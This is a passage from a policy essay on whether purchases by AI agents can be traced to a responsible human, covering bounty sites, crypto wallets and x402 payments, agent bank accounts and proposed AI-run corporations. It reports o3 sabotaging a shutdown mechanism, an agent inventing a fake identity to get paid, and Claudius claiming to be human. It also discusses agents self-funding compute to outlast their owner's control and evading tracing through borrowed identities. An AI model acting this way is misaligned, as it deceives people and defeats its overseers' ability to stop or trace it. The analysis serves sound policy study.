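Later evidence suggests that the site is still mostly used by humans to hire other humans. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected at the end of May. Of these, 676 (87%) were labeled human, 72 agent or bot, and 31 "other". More than half of the 779 had already been canceled, and about half required no physical action. Two rival sites were almost empty. The labels were unreliable in February, so the 87% figure is weak evidence by itself. But the founder, Alexander Liteplo, also told the newspaper El País that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). He has no obvious reason to understate how often agents hire humans, since that is what made his business famous.

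The documented jobs are mostly odd or promotional. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes holding signs in public as the site's standard gig, and notes that one agent behind such a stunt had human handlers. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that said an AI had hired them. According to Pérez Colomé, the offer came from an artist who wanted to test the platform. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how a WIRED reporter offered himself for hire and earned nothing in two days. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

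A job in Porto is more useful to the skeptics. It paid €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did it even though the listing gave no purpose, and collecting a boxed pump is a much more ordinary request. The evidence shows that the recruiting channel exists and that some workers ask few questions, but it doesn't show an agent borrowing a bank account or hiring a nominee on its own initiative.

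### Whom the worker works for

A worker who carries the pump across town may want to know who owes him the money. Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asks a harder question about who the employer is when an agent hires someone to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle.

The agent cannot be a party to the worker's contract. JURIST lists the remaining candidates as the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The rules on electronic agents favor treating whoever used the agent to make the offer as the other party, so in principle the worker has a contract with somebody. A platform's terms could make clear who that is, but not all do. KlawWorker's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), from a smaller marketplace, defines the requesters as "AI agents or their operators", which treats software as a possible party and leaves it unclear whom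 the worker has a contract with.

Meta set stricter terms for Moltbook, its social platform for AI agents. According to *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, the terms give agents no legal standing and make human users solely responsible for what their agents do. This is clearer, but it does not solve the problem of borrowed names, because if a registered user lends his account to a stranger, the terms hold the lender responsible.

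Courts face the same difficulty outside contract law. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, indicated that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick, writing at Techdirt, thought the hard part was working out which person that is.

### Helpers as witnesses

People who trust tracing can reasonably reply that a controller who borrows identities adds humans to the purchase. The person who lent his identity knows that somebody paid him, the nominee has kept the emails, and whoever collected the pump remembers where he took it. Any of them might complain about late payment, lose his nerve, or trade what he knows for a lighter sentence. A detective can also apply for the job, since the listing is open to 500 strangers.

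The risk grows with the number of helpers. If each of *n* helpers independently has a chance *p* of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one of them does is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of exposure is 3% with one helper, 26% with ten, and 78% with fifty. An agent's ability to recruit hundreds of helpers is therefore a risk to it as well as an advantage.

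Public recruiting also lets the platform inspect the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules, such as a search for phrases about creating accounts, which together flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after studying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The work leaves records too, since YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings asked for something that identified the worker and 37% asked for photographs.

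Those records mostly describe the worker, however, and the investigator is trying to identify the requester. The payment is more likely to help. According to the JURIST article, RentAHuman's payment page shows that money moves by ordinary card and bank transfer, so a bank or card company will have a name for a requester who pays that way, though that name could also be borrowed.

Exposing a purchase is also easier than identifying its controller. Suppose only one exposure in ten leads to the controller, because most helpers know only a username. With ten helpers, the scheme has a 26% chance of coming to light, but the chance of finding the controller is about 3%. JURIST warns that an agent could make this worse by dividing a task into harmless-looking errands, so that no worker sees what they add up to. A worker who doesn't know the purpose of his errand has no reason to report it to the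 police, though he also has no reason to lie if they question him.

A case that didn't involve AI agents shows how an investigation can stop at the helper. North Korean programmers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and an Arizona woman kept their work laptops running in her home so that the programmers seemed to be in the country. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison, while the programmers were overseas. Her sentence may well discourage others from hosting laptops, but it does much less to discourage the programmers.

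Still, exposure can stop purchases even when it doesn't lead to anyone who can be punished. Once a lender talks, his bank can close the account and the supplier can cancel whatever it hasn't shipped. If an agent has no controller, this may be all the authorities can do, and it could be enough if new lenders are hard to find. This reply is weaker for stolen and synthetic identities, because there is no lender or nominee who could talk. The most likely witness to a pump purchase made that way is the person who picks up the package.

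## The case that agents no longer need a person's account

Using a borrowed card or a hired nominee still puts a person's name in a bank's records. Many people in the cryptocurrency business expect agents to stop using banks, which would leave no such record. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made this argument in a post on March 9, 2026, according to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*. An agent cannot open a bank account because it cannot pass the identity check, but it can have a crypto wallet, which requires only a secret key. Armstrong expected more agents than humans to be making transactions "very soon".

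He has a commercial interest in this, since Coinbase had begun offering wallets for agents a month earlier, but he is right about the rule. It is less clear how much an agent can buy with a wallet, or whether the agents that reportedly have their own bank accounts have found a way around the rule.

### A key instead of a name

Wallets exist on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum and similar networks, including Coinbase's own network, Base, a wallet starts with a random whole number *k* between 1 and roughly 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. This is the private key. The wallet software multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k* to get the public key:

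*K = k × G*

Computing the public key *K* from the private key *k* takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *k* from *K*. The software then runs *K* through a hash function and keeps the last 20 bytes of the result as the wallet's address. All of this can be done offline, without filling in a form.

Anyone can send money to the address. The holder spends it by signing a message with *k*, and the network checks that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough. Having an account therefore means knowing a number, which an agent can do. The agent's owner, the company that hosts it, or a thief who broke into the server may also know the number, and the ledger looks the same no matter who signs.

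In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) objects that today's agents always depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and proposes making them "economic peers" of humans. Agents would create their own keys and build up reputations on the blockchain. Since nobody can sue an agent, smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, would do some of the work of courts. For example, an agent that hires another to run a computation would deposit the fee in a smart contract, which would release the money after checking a proof that the work was complete. Agents would use their earnings to buy processors and electricity without needing a human's money.

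This is a proposal, and it does not make agents fully independent of people. Xu recommends relying at first on a human sponsor to pay when an agent does harm, then moving gradually to insurance and to deposits that a misbehaving agent would forfeit. A sponsored agent has a person behind it, as the nursery's agent does, except that no bank has checked who the sponsor is.

### How an x402 payment works

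The most widely used system for these payments is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for servers that charge for content, but that hardly anyone went on to use. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps in a payment.

Suppose the nursery's agent wants a detailed frost forecast, which a weather service sells for one cent. The agent asks the service's server for the forecast, much as a browser asks for a page. The server replies with the code 402, the price, the currency and network it accepts, and the address to pay.

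The agent's wallet software then signs an authorization to transfer one cent, nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin (a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar). The authorization includes the two addresses, the amount, how long it is valid, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from reusing the authorization. The agent resends its original request with the authorization attached.

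The server usually hands the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain. Once the network confirms the transfer, the server sends the forecast and a receipt. The facilitator also pays the network's fee, but according to the crypto investment firm Galaxy, it never holds the money or the key.

The agent did not open an account with the weather service or give a name, and no human approved the payment. A card payment would not have worked at this price. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would be about thirty times the price of a one-cent forecast. On the $900 pump, the same rate comes to $26.40, which pump sellers have long been willing to pay.

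### What the payments buy

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three networks since May 2025. They were worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. According to the website TFTC, Coinbase's own totals in April 2026 were 165 million payments, $50 million and roughly 69,000 active agents.

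Most of these payments were probably not purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the money left the payer's control in 136.7 million payments made on Base up to late June. In 21% of them it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

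These payments are easy to manufacture because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that about $356,000 in fees would reproduce the entire count. They could trace only $187,861 to an outside seller listed in Coinbase's catalog of x402 services. Independent trade could total as much as $20.3 million, because some linked wallets may belong to platforms with real customers, and some unlisted recipients may be real businesses.

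Even a genuine purchase may not involve an agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace on the blockchain. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a loose test, which counted any payer that made small payments of varying size, agents accounted for 7.5% of this. Under a strict test, which also required months of activity and either an entry in a public registry of agents or purchases from more than one seller, they accounted for 0.6%. That puts agents' spending between $150,000 and $1.9 million over about sixteen months. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price, but estimates agents' recent spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

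In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine reports that agents buy copies of web pages at a cent per query, remote browser sessions, generated images and contact details for sales teams. Although Levine invests in crypto companies, the article revises a reported $24 million in monthly payments down to $1.6 million. The data for the article came from a seller that accepts x402 and cost 47 cents in total.

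The shift toward larger payments is weak evidence that agents have begun to make bigger purchases. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that payments above $1 rose from about half of the total value to 95% by early 2026, according to crypto.news. But Hodge found that in the first half of 2026 most of the money went through a single payment contract rather than to a wide range of merchants. Before that, much of the money had gone into speculative tokens.

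### Meow: an agent fills in the application

An agent that needs to buy a pump will usually have to pay from a bank account. In 2026 three companies announced that agents could have bank accounts. In each case, the relevant questions are who the bank's customer is, who owns the money and who signed.

Meow, a financial technology company, offers business accounts through partner banks. Its announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), said that a user could tell Claude or ChatGPT to open a checking account, and that the agent would handle everything from the application to the first wire transfer. The post lists KYC among the steps the agent can complete, but later says that sensitive steps go through a secure link: "The agent initiates, you verify".

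Two weeks later, Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) described the process from a user's perspective. An investor typed one prompt and watched the agent work through the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. The post states that "the agent isn't the legal account holder". The holder is still a human or a company. Archetype has invested in Meow and has good reason to make the product sound revolutionary, so the concession is convincing.

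The user's business is therefore the bank's customer and owns the money, and the user signs. By default the user also approves each payment, but Archetype describes settings that range from human approval to full autonomy. Someone who chose full autonomy could spend a minute on the verification documents and never look at the account again. One of the nominees from the previous section could do the same for a fee.

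In May, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could also set up the company that would hold the account, in any US state, and that each agent could run its own limited liability company, or LLC. Arvanaghi writes that "Each agent gets to be a real business now," but in law the LLC is the business, and the agent is something it uses. He also assures users that they "stay in control of the money", which suggests that the users own the company.

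The service makes it much cheaper to put a company between a person and an agent's purchases. Meow recommends this to limit the "blast radius", meaning that trouble in one project should not spread to the others. If the nursery owner gave her pest-control agent its own LLC, the beekeeper might find that a company with $300 in its account had bought the insecticide. He would have to look for the person behind it, although the bank should have asked for her name when the account was opened.

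### Manfred: a company with a tax number

ClawBank, a small company that builds financial tools for agents, announced on May 1, 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed its own corporation. Manfred also had an employer identification number (a business's taxpayer number), an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. According to Claw Times, Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told the news site CoinDesk that to the company's knowledge no agent had done this before. The agent posted the line "I do not need permission to exist" as part of a manifesto.

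Manfred registered the company as an LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews, and the bank account is in the LLC's name, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). The bank's customer is therefore the LLC, an ordinary legal person. Ohio also requires every LLC to appoint a resident or another company in the state to accept legal papers on its behalf.

The Internal Revenue Service does not distinguish between humans and agents filling in an application for an EIN, and Claw Times suggests that this is how Manfred got its EIN. But the application, Form SS-4, must name a "responsible party" and give that party's own taxpayer number. Unless the applicant is a government body, the IRS requires the responsible party to be a human. Either Manfred's form included a human's number or it was false. Claw Times names neither an owner nor a signatory. Conder, who also runs a software company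 in Ohio, is the obvious candidate for the responsible party, but ClawBank could have used someone else.

BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company, considers the episode a breakthrough because crypto enthusiasts have spent ten years trying to get legal personality for DAOs, organizations whose members govern them through code. The comparison is misleading, since DAOs had trouble largely because their members did not want to name particular people on official forms. Anyone willing to do that has long been able to set up an LLC in an afternoon.

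If no human told Manfred what to do next at any step, as Claw Times puts it, that is still impressive. A few years ago no program could have completed a state registration, a tax form and a bank application. But the idea of forming a company seems to have come from ClawBank, which had a product to advertise. In a later ClawBank demonstration, two agents negotiated the sale of a logo. According to Unchained, Conder described his instructions to them as "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". The agents chose what to trade, and the contract was between the companies.

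### Ant: an account with a guarantee

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced its Account for Agent on September 18, 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an agent can hold, with identity checks on the agent, real-time monitoring and a way for the business to step in.

"Hold" probably has a looser meaning here than in banking law. The business can intervene because the agent is spending the business's money, so the business is presumably Ant's customer, and its owners or managers presumably signed for the account. Ant has also promised to cover all losses when someone tricks an agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. That promise makes sense only if a person or firm would otherwise bear the loss, because an agent with no property of its own can't bear it.

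The check on the agent's identity is new. With an account made for agents, the provider can record that the agent placed the order, which the nursery owner's bank could not do. The provider can also stop the agent without freezing the rest of the business's money. Such an account would probably make purchases easier to trace.

### Agents that earn their money

A new wallet is empty, and if a person funds it, the agent still depends on that person, at least at the start. Xu's plan therefore requires agents that can earn enough to cover their own expenses.

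The Inverted Passion blog post *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a simulation in which the author told agents to make money by any means necessary. One agent signed up at a site that pays small tips in bitcoin, entered a payout address and submitted five answers in the hope of a $10 tip. Nobody approved the answers, so it earned nothing. When another site asked for its real name and identity, it made up a name, birthday, American address, phone number and education. It also made up an answer to the CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), which the simulator rejected. A second agent, which had far fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), kept reminding itself to stay within the law.

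The simulation suggests that an identity check can keep an agent from being paid, even in bitcoin. The first agent responded by inventing a person, which is the first step in creating a synthetic identity. However, a simulation is weak evidence of what real websites would allow, and newer agents may well do better at the work.

Agents have also tried to earn money by running a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small store in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of its model Claude called Claudius. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

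Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, but people did everything that required a body or a legal identity. Staff from Andon Labs, the startup that ran the experiment with Anthropic, filled the shelves, and Andon Labs also played the part of the wholesaler. The shop needed no lease of its own because it stood on Anthropic's premises. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app that requires its users to be people or businesses. For a while Claudius told them to send the money to a Venmo account it had made up, which could not receive payments.

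### Where the wallet is a real exception

Meow, Manfred and Ant all leave a person or firm as the bank's customer, but a self-held wallet does not. An agent with a key and some USDC can buy a forecast, a database query or an hour of computing from any seller that accepts x402, without anyone checking a name along the way.

Computing is the purchase that matters most for control. If the nursery's agent paid for its own servers from a wallet, it would keep running after the bank cancelled the owner's card. She could still empty the wallet if she had kept a copy of the key.

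Wallets also depend on gatekeepers more than Armstrong's argument implies. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from moving its tokens. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 64% of payments on Base. A user could switch to another token or do without a facilitator, but would have fewer sellers to choose from.

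Identifying the controller is harder. The ledger is public and permanent, so an investigator can follow the money, often to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. Ling and colleagues add that some companies hold wallets for their users' agents, so an investigator can at least ask the company about its customer. But x402 does not record who is responsible for a payment. Hodge notes that owners can declare themselves in public registries, though most do not, and nobody verifies the declarations. The payments are also too small to trigger most banks' alerts and too numerous for anyone to review one by one.

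The earlier example, which used invented figures, assumed that when people used their own accounts, the records led to a person 95% of the time. Supervising the agent, which costs $5,000 in that example, would stop being worthwhile if that chance fell below about 19%. Nobody knows the real chance of tracing a wallet to a person, and it surely depends on how carefully the controller funded the wallet.

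The wallet is much less useful for buying a pump than for buying a frost forecast. The forecast arrives seconds after the agent pays for it, and if the seller cheats, the agent loses one cent. With the pump, $900 leaves the wallet days before the box arrives, and a blockchain transfer cannot be reversed the way a disputed card charge can. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a way to add refunds and delayed delivery to stablecoin payments. A smart contract could also hold the $900 until the pump arrived, but it would need confirmation of the delivery. Xu lists this among the unsolved problems, because a program can check a proof of computation but cannot check on its own whether a pump has arrived. Someone trustworthy, most likely the carrier, would have to report the delivery.

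Some websites sell gift cards for cryptocurrency, so the agent could still buy from sellers that don't take stablecoins. It would receive a code in seconds and could spend it at the pump supplier's guest checkout. The limits on prepaid cards would then apply, and the agent would still need a person to pick up the box.

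## The case for registered companies run by AI

When an AI agent buys something, the purchase may be in nobody's name if the agent pays from a wallet it holds itself, or in the wrong person's name if it uses a borrowed card. To deal with both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. They would give agents this lawful way to own and spend money, then make it hard for them to spend any other way. They agree that a human should pay when a human could have prevented the harm. But they expect many cases in which no human could have, and in those cases they want courts to be able to fine the A-corp.

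### A company with a key

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court like any other company, and it would continue to exist as AIs joined and left it. The nursery owner might set one up with $3,000 and a number in a public registry. The company would then buy and own the pump.

An A-corp would differ from an ordinary company in how outsiders know that it has acted. A supplier dealing with an ordinary company can ask who is on the phone and whether the directors gave that person authority. Those questions have no good answers when many short-lived copies of a program do the work. An act would therefore count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate, made with a secret key much like the one that controls a crypto wallet.

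The owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law lets the company do. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers, and can revoke them. In the paper's example, one copy may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. At the nursery, the copy that buys parts might get a token to spend up to $1,000 at irrigation suppliers until the end of the month. The supplier's system would check the signature against a public key in the registry and, if the registry also listed the token's limits, confirm that a $900 pump fell within them. The supplier would not need to know which copy placed the order. Investigators could later trace the signatures from the token to the master key, and from there to the owner.

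This rule is stricter than the one for human staff. An employer can sometimes escape liability for what a worker does for their own purposes outside the job, but an A-corp could never escape liability for what one of its AIs does, because the law would not recognize the AI as separate from the company. If a copy with a broad enough token bought ninety pumps, the company would be bound by the purchase.

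Anyone forming an A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only when the registry recorded it, as with land. The owners would have limited liability by default. The nursery owner could lose her $3,000, but not her house, unless she had underfunded the company, mixed its money with her own, used it for fraud or told the agent to do something wrongful. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it worked better.

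### Why a name is not enough

To explain why they want the law to reach the agent as well as its owner, Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree in a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart should pay if a manager ordered the killings, or if the company could easily have screened the man out. Usually neither is true, and no employer can watch all its staff all the time. The employee, however, knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it, so the law needs a way to give him a reason not to.

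They put the owner of an agent in Wal-Mart's position. The nursery's agent got its goals from its training data, the rewards its developer gave it, its provider's standing instructions and a short instruction about aphids. Nobody knows exactly what goals that mixture produced. DeMott thought that a program could not go on a frolic, but on this account an agent can do something very similar. If the owner could not have foreseen the insecticide, a larger fine would not have made her supervise better, though it might have persuaded her not to use an agent at all.

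The analogy is weaker for punishment. A murderer loses his own liberty, but a fine on an A-corp takes money that ultimately belongs to a human, so it deters the AI only if the AI has some use for that money.

The fine also has to reach the right AI. This is the purpose of thick identity, the separation of AI agents into lasting units with their own goals. The paper illustrates it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to everything and hand Betty her savings before a court can take them. A court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so it has to know how their goals are related, which is very hard to find out for copies of a model.

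Arbel and colleagues would leave this sorting to the companies. Every agent needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on. If those resources belong to an A-corp, the AI with the master key has a reason to be careful about sharing it. Suppose that AI wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy, which wants to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The keyholder might let the copy compare taxi fares but not touch the money. If it trusted an AI with a different goal, the two would soon race to spend the same funds, and the company would fail. The companies that survived would be those whose managers shared a goal, and they would avoid torts because damages would leave them less money to pursue it.

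### Would an agent protect the company's money?

This requires only that an agent tend to choose actions that leave it able to reach its goal, not that it feel fear or regret. The paper invites skeptics to try an interactive simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal payoffs change. The simulation is some evidence that models can respond to a penalty described to them, but much weaker evidence that an agent would look after a real bank balance for months. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, managed its balance poorly, although newer agents may be more careful.

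The threat of a lawsuit may also have little effect on an agent that runs only briefly. An agent that expects to run the nursery for years has a use for the money it could lose next year, but one told to get rid of the aphids by Friday may have finished and stopped running long before the beekeeper's lawyer files suit.

An agent also might not regard the company's survival as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". If such a small change in wording matters, what a model protects may not be stable. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train AIs inside A-corps, so that the company's losses count against the AIs from the start.

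Even an agent that guarded the money perfectly might be careless with other people's property, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Let *p* be the chance that a precaution prevents an accident, *H* the harm, *A* the company's assets and *c* the cost of the precaution. If courts always make the company pay what it can, guarding the money favors the precaution only when

*p × (the smaller of H and A) > c*

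Suppose that a certified applicator would charge $500 to spray safely, and that spraying without one carries a 5% chance of killing hives worth $16,000. The expected harm is $800, so the applicator is worth hiring. But a company with $3,000 has an expected loss of only $150, and its agent would save money by doing without. The agent would hire the applicator only if the company had more than $10,000. (These figures are invented.)

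Competition would not reliably eliminate such companies. Over twenty jobs, a company that never hired the applicator would save $10,000, and its owner could withdraw the savings as she went along. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose AI had different goals might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. Creditors can sometimes recover money that an owner withdrew to avoid them, and a court can make the owner of an underfunded company pay. Both remedies require suing a human, which the A-corp was supposed to make less necessary. A legislature could instead require minimum capital or insurance, which seems the better fix, though it would make a small A-corp more expensive to run.

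### Acting outside the company

An agent that might lose the company's money could also do its risky business outside the company. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not prevent this. A bank or a large supplier might insist on a certificate, but the beekeeper never chose to deal with the nursery's agent and so had no chance to ask for one. Some agents would present false certificates. Some sellers, such as drug dealers, would prefer not to know who is buying, and many honest sellers would not want to pay for the check.

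Proponents want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to use a registered A-corp, and businesses that deal with agents to check their credentials. A seller that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

However, the proposal deliberately adds no checks for human shoppers. An agent could therefore buy a pump online without forging a certificate, by claiming to be human, using guest checkout and paying with someone else's card. The supplier can demand a certificate only if it knows that the buyer is software, and it usually cannot determine that from its checkout form. The paper lists "criminal evasion through identity-switching" among the objections it will address, but the replies that follow deal with other matters.

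It offers a partial answer in its discussion of AIs that copy themselves to escape control. A copy without money cannot do anything until someone runs it. If sellers of computing power had to check for an A-corp, an unregistered agent would struggle to stay in operation. This is more promising than policing pump suppliers, since the large sellers of computing power are few and already bill their customers. But some sellers now accept payment from wallets without asking for a name, and the rule would have to cover them too. The rule also would not stop a registered agent from using its lawful computing power to place an order under a borrowed name.

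### Companies with no human inside

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) expected matters to get much worse with companies controlled by an algorithm, where no human takes part in decisions or can modify the program. LoPucki argues that such companies would prosper "first and most" in crime, because their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest there. They have no body to arrest, and the threat of death or capture would not deter them. The company form would give the algorithm a respectable name to trade under and hide the fact that no human was in charge.

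LoPucki also doubted that governments would stop AI from running companies. A company can form in one place, operate in another and move if the rules change, and governments compete for registration fees. In the mid-2000s, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from companies registered there. A state that required companies to disclose who controlled them would risk losing them to states without that rule.

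Arbel and colleagues reply that the A-corp reverses this analysis, because it would have known owners and assets that a court could seize. They would deny companies that flee to lax jurisdictions access to American markets and computing. The reply works for companies that register as A-corps, but LoPucki's criminal would have no reason to register one and could go on using an ordinary company.

Existing law may allow that company to have no human members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to do this with a limited liability company (LLC). A founder forms the LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder then transfers the program and its equipment to the company and resigns, leaving an LLC with no members.

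Matt Scherer, the main critic of this argument, replies that statutes such as New York's define an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company without members stops being an LLC. He thinks courts would let a memberless company exist only briefly. Bayern answers that a definition does not override the operative parts of a statute, and that New York's dissolution rules let some LLCs survive the loss of their last member.

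Bayern offers alternatives in case Scherer is right. The founder could form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and leave both. LoPucki considers Bayern's reading of the memberless statutes questionable but accepts that this two-company arrangement would work. The founder could also pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote no every time. Only one state would have to allow such a scheme, because the others generally defer to the state of formation on a company's internal affairs. Bayern adds that someone could simply put a false member's name on the forms.

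These companies would still be subject to lawsuits and regulation, but an investigator looking for an owner might find only another company. Knobel's proposal in ACAMS Today to require at least one accountable human in every company would rule out the circular pair if officials checked again whenever ownership changed. Otherwise, an agent could buy a company that had already passed the check. The A-corp's ownership rule would also rule out the circular pair, but only for companies that registered as A-corps.

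Another worry is that lawful companies might give AIs too much power. An AI could behave well until it had enough money to stop doing so, or AI-run companies could gradually come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that capable agents will seek resources anyway, and that courts can find and seize money in a registered company more easily than money hidden elsewhere. Voters could also tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. This answer is reasonable as long as governments remain strong enough to collect the money.

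### Who keeps a list of owners

The A-corp depends on identifiable owners, and the United States has recently largely stopped trying to identify the owners of ordinary companies. In 2018, LoPucki noted that a bill requiring companies to disclose who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years and stood little chance. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, at the start of 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

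In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule took effect on August 14, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN will also delete the information it has collected about Americans. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a state must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, and they report only their foreign owners.

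If the nursery owner formed a Delaware LLC for her AI agent, she would not have to report her ownership to FinCEN. Delaware would not require her to disclose it either, since the formation certificate needs little more than the company's name and the details of a registered agent to receive legal papers. Her bank and the tax authorities would probably have a human's name, but investigators would have to request it from them, and it might belong to a nominee.

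This undermines one reason to expect people to comply with the A-corp proposal, though it does not refute the proposal, which would create its own disclosure duty. Limited liability is meant to attract owners to the A-corp, but an ordinary LLC already offers it, and now does so without a federal ownership report. Someone who wanted to keep her distance from an agent would choose the LLC. A mandate could forbid her to let an agent run it, but to enforce that, the state would have to find out who, or what, makes an LLC's decisions.

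### States that refuse AI personhood

Several states have taken what looks like the opposite approach. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four that have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and now Tennessee. Tennessee's governor signed its ban, Senate Bill 837, in spring 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022.

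Some newer bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. A Missouri House bill defines a person as "explicitly excluding any AI system". In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law that would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

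The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Ohio's sponsor appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image, while Utah's wanted to stop personhood from being "weaponized". The article objects that such bills write certainty about consciousness into law. That objection has little bearing on the A-corp, which does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Camuel's concern about shields is more relevant, because limited liability is a shield against debts, though not against prosecution.

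The company would not always shield its owner from liability. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, former federal judge Katherine Forrest says that when one legal person owns another, the owner's liability depends, among other things, on whether the two observed corporate formalities and whether the owner expected the conduct. The second test could protect the nursery owner when the agent does something she did not expect, which is the case that worries Arbel and colleagues.

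The enacted bans probably do not forbid A-corps, because the company is the legal person, not the AI. AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation, and Tennessee even has a separate statute for organizations governed by an algorithm. Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin are a more serious obstacle because they would also prevent AI from owning property or holding corporate office. An A-corp could satisfy the property restriction, since the company would own everything, but the restriction on holding office might rule out its AI manager. In Ohio, that restriction could also raise questions about Manfred's LLC.

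The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as an option in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it. Knobel points out in ACAMS Today that forming a British company still requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, but he worries that an AI agent applying online could invent both.

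## How often identity checks name the wrong person

When an agent buys a pump, the name in the bank's file may belong to someone other than the agent's controller. People who trust tracing and people who doubt it disagree partly about how often this happens. The earlier deterrence example used rates of 10% for people who mostly use their own accounts and 90% for people who mostly use someone else's, but only to show the arithmetic.

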